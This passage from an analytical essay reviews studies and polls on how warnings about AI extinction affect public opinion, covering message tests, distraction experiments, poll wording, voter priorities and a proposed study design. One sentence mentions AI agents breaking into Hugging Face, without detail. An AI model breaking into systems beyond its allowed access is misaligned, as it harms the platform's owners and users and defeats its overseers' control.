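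The surveys can't show what made more people aware. OpenAI released ChatGPT days before the first survey, and by April 2023 at least 80% of participants had heard of ChatGPT. The Observatory thinks news coverage of ChatGPT may explain the first increase. The pause letter had also appeared by then, and the surveys can't separate its effect from that of the news coverage.

### Minutes after the message

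In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven news articles and videos by surveying people before and after they saw an item, with 50 Americans for each. The share who ranked AI higher as a cause of extinction afterwards was 52% for an article in *The Economist*, 48% for items from CNN and CNBC and for Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, and about 30% for two items from Fox News. Average concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Participants' average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose by 4 to 11 percentage points.

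The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive, because over 80% of participants trusted *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, but only 55% to 62% trusted Fox News. But the items also differed in content. The Fox video showed the White House responding to concerns about AI, while CNN and CNBC had professors arguing for a pause. Testing the effect of trust would require showing the same article under different outlets' names. With only 50 people per item, the gap between 52% and 48% is two people.

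The Observatory had an interest in finding that such messages work. One of the seven items was an article that its director, Otto Barten, wrote with Roman Yampolskiy. But the Observatory reported that this article was among the two that raised the estimates least.

The main weakness is the lack of a control group. Someone asked to list threats to humanity just after reading about AI will easily think of AI. An article about asteroids would probably bring asteroids to mind in the same way. The Observatory acknowledged that it had measured only short-term effects and relied on what people said about themselves.

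Kestin and Soares used the same design at the Harvard event of March 2026. They also had an interest in the result, since Soares gave the talk and Kestin chaired the discussion. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin put questions and counterarguments to him for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

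| Familiarity with the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Because people chose from a few ranges, the median could only move a whole range at a time, so the shift in their answers may have been small.

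The talk seems to have persuaded newcomers most, which is plausible because the arguments were new to them. But the 60% who moved up were only nine people, and only two experts moved down. The surveys also asked about familiarity only at the end, when the talk might have changed how much people thought they had known. Newcomers became more worried, and their confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, but listening to one invited speaker defend his book for an hour can easily make people more confident whether or not he is right.

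This study also had no control group, and its audience was far from typical. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard such a talk may feel they ought to report more worry, even anonymously. People who left early or ignored the second survey may also have been less impressed than those who answered it.

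A third test, unconnected to any campaign, comes from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The study mainly examined whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, and found little sign that it does. To check that their method could detect a change, the researchers gave another group of Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic dangers. Of the 100 people recruited for this group, 97 passed a reading test and stayed in the analysis.

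After reading, these people took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they hadn't. For faith in safety testing, the figure was about 37. Views on who is responsible for harm and on whether AI will replace human work mostly stayed the same. The result on loss of control, the topic most closely related to extinction, was inconclusive.

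The change in views on society is better supported than the change in views on safety testing because the researchers asked the same question before and after. On safety testing, they asked different questions the second time, and in the same order for everyone, so some of the apparent change may come from the questions or their order. They also compared the "Doomsday" readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers. All three tests show that a warning can change what people say the same day, but none of the researchers checked later how much of the change remained.

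### Jobs and children before extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns should talk about harms close to people's lives. They tested this on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which promotes public engagement with AI risk, and a third works for the campaign agency Blue State. They share the campaigners' aim of preventing catastrophe, but they also had an interest in showing that their strategy works.

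The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last. It ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

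The researchers wanted to know which messages would "mobilise" people, meaning make them likely to take action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They measured this by asking people to choose between messages, without requiring them to sign or write anything. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore produce less political action than its score suggests.

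Forcing people to choose between messages prevents them from calling every one excellent, but the resulting scores are relative. Suppose a message about jobs would lead 30 people in 1,000 to write to a representative, and one about extinction would lead 29. If everyone could tell which was slightly better, the method would give the two very different scores. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One odd message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, pulled down the average for mental health.

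Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the poor result. People avoid thinking about their own death, so they dismiss whatever reminds them of it. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. And they engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, which is hard with an AI takeover because nobody has experienced one.

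The researchers admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this happens with warnings about AI. Their results also fit the first explanation poorly. In the focus groups, people discussing harm to children repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, and the theme of children did very well. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet that theme did better than existential risk. The explanation could still be right if people avoid only the thought of their own death, but the researchers didn't test that.

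The second explanation applies to an argument about fast progress, and a short message about extinction may not make one. The third fits the ranking best, since most people have a job or know a child. But respondents may also have thought extinction was less likely than unemployment. To separate these two possibilities, researchers could ask each respondent how likely each danger is, then compare the messages among people who rate both equally likely.

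The test also took place before AI agents broke into Hugging Face and before the warnings from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that the dangers of runaway AI were abstract, and these events may have made them seem less abstract. Nobody has since published a repeat of the test.

### The claim that extinction is a distraction

Some critics think that successful warnings about extinction do harm by drawing attention away from what AI is already doing to people. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The present harms include biased decisions about loans and jobs, false information and fake pornography. Some critics add that AI companies benefit when politicians focus on the far future instead of the companies' current products.

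In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested for such distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance and used Prolific to recruit 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

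The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with opening lines, one group about existential risks from AI, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

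Headlines about extinction raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential risks by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points. It should have fallen if the headlines distracted people from present harms.

In the second experiment, one result favoured the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and even if none were true, three or four would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly failed the test. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance.

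In every group of the third experiment, participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of both as roughly equal, which is surprising if existential harm means human extinction. The rating scale stopped at 10, which left little room to show how much worse extinction would be, and some participants may not have been picturing extinction.

The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the claim, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias. But the claim is also about competition for limited space, which the experiments didn't recreate. For example, an editor with room for five stories about AI might replace two about biased hiring software with two about extinction. In the experiments, one group read about extinction in addition to whatever it already knew, and the researchers compared it with people who read nothing.

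Institutions also have limited time and money. A legislative committee has only so many days for hearings, and a foundation that spends more on preventing extinction may have less for studying discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people describe AI, concludes that the experiments are evidence against warnings distracting individuals from other problems, but do not show how warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement of May 2023, still covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks, though nobody can know what it would have covered without the warnings.

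Hoes stated the finding more cautiously than her paper's title does. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she said discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems. A proper test of the claim would count what newspapers print, what committees discuss and what foundations fund, then compare institutions that took up the subject of extinction with similar ones that didn't.

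### What counts as a majority

Polls differ on whether most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity, depending on the question asked. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely this was, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The research firm Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, days after Coxon and Hubinger's posts. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

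These answers add up to 63%, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) accurately described the respondents who gave them as a majority who see a risk. But someone who sees a "moderate" risk may think extinction quite unlikely, and without the "moderate" answers the total is 37%. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

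| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2026 | Named AI, unprompted, among three possible causes of extinction | 24% |
| Politico, September 2026 | The risk is significant or destruction almost certain | 37% |
| Yahoo News, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Politico, September 2026 | The risk is at least moderate | 63% |
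| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned about human survival | 73% |

The figures come from different samples and dates, so wording may not explain all of the gap between 24% and 73%. But the pattern makes sense, because the first question requires people to think of AI themselves. The last question names the danger and asks only about concern, which people can feel about something improbable. Two of the figures come from the same answers to the same question, and differ by 26 points because they group those answers differently.

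Answers about what to do are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reports another September poll, also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Many people who would accept a pause probably prefer something milder if a pollster offers it, so a campaign for a pause and a company that opposes one could each cite a genuine poll.

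SmarterArticles says that the September warnings changed poll results, but the increase it describes compares YouGov's 53% with Public First's 63%, which come from different questions. Comparing answers to the same question over time is safer. In September Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from its result in March. That question wasn't about extinction, but the results give no sign that the warnings turned the public against AI in general.

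YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A national average would show a moderate rise and hide this difference. People may be following politicians, since Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and President Trump dismisses the danger. If so, further warnings may convince mostly people who already dislike Trump's policy. The Politico poll showed a smaller divide, with 72% of people on the left and 61% of those on the right seeing at least a moderate risk when its three answers are added up.

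### Worried about AI, voting on other things

Concern about AI has not made it a leading issue in elections. The polling company Gallup reported just before the November 2026 midterms that the economy, health care and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). In the Seismic Foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

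AI's absence from the 16 worries Gallup measured in March 2026, which SmarterArticles points out, is weak evidence that the public ranks AI low. Gallup chose the list, and respondents couldn't pick a worry that wasn't on it.

When pollsters do list AI, it can rank high. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a survey by Chapman University in California in which the fear that AI will harm the political process ranked third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and the fear that it will hurt the economy ranked seventh. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the survey, puts the shares who were afraid or very afraid at 51.9% and 49.7% of the 1,221 adults questioned in April. Chapman had included these questions for the first time, so the results can't show that AI is "climbing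 the ranks", as Marketplace's presenter put it. Both fears are also about politics and the economy, which people already worry about.

When a poll lets people rate every issue as important, it measures concern but not salience. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an October poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Those answers can't show which people would choose if the government had time for only one.

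People can also believe in a danger and have good reasons to rank it low. Extinction may never happen, and voters can't tell which candidate would prevent it, whereas a medical bill is due this month. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota interviewed for the October article, said his main concern about AI was losing his job. He also mentioned *The Terminator* and said he couldn't control where the technology went. In the poll, few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, so even a voter who ranked the subject first would have had trouble deciding how to vote.

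Polls that ask voters to list their priorities may understate how much AI matters to them. Someone who fears that AI will take their job may name the economy as their main concern. Trippenbach and colleagues think most people see AI as part of a larger set of pressures that make life less secure. However, these polls wouldn't miss many people who are mainly worried about extinction.

Some of the agreement is also shallow. The Existential Risk Observatory found that many people who didn't see AI as an existential danger still gave a probability of extinction when asked, sometimes a high one. People often answer questions they have never considered because they want to be helpful. Similarly, in the experiment on question format, the public's estimate fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when researchers changed the form of the question. Beliefs that people form only when asked are unlikely to decide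 how they vote.

### How to measure a lasting effect

A study that measured the lasting effect of a campaign film would need a control group and a survey months later. Researchers would first survey a representative sample about many public issues, so that nobody could guess the subject. A few weeks later they would show the campaign's film to a randomly chosen half of the sample, and an equally long film on something unrelated, such as road safety, to the other half. They would question everyone again the next day and after six months, preferably under another organisation's name so that participants didn't connect the survey with the film.

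Each survey would begin by asking people to name threats to humanity without help. It would then ask them to rank AI against other political issues, and only afterwards how worried they were about it, because a direct question about AI could influence the other answers. These are invented results for the share who name AI unprompted:

| Group | Before | Next day | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
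| Campaign film | 24% | 40% | 31% |
| Road safety film | 24% | 25% | 28% |

Without a control group, a researcher who stopped after a day would report a gain of 16 percentage points, and one who waited six months would report 7. But the people who saw the road safety film also became more aware over those months, presumably because of the news. The lasting effect of the campaign film is the difference between the two groups at the end:

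31% − 28% = 3 percentage points

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, the researchers would need about 3,600 people in each group at the final survey. If a third of the participants dropped out, they would need to start with about 5,400 in each. The Observatory had 50 people for each article or video, and the Harvard study had 89 in total.

The researchers should also observe what people do. They could offer every participant the same link for writing to a representative and count the messages from each group. They should ask about hopelessness as well. A neutral team should run the study and publish its planned analysis before collecting any data.

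This design suits a film or an article better than posters, because researchers can't control which residents of a town see a poster. They could instead put posters in 20 towns chosen at random from 40 similar ones and compare the two groups of towns. Adding towns would usually improve the comparison more than questioning more people in each. A group that wanted to advertise everywhere could still run the test by starting in the 20 chosen towns and waiting six months before putting up posters in the others.
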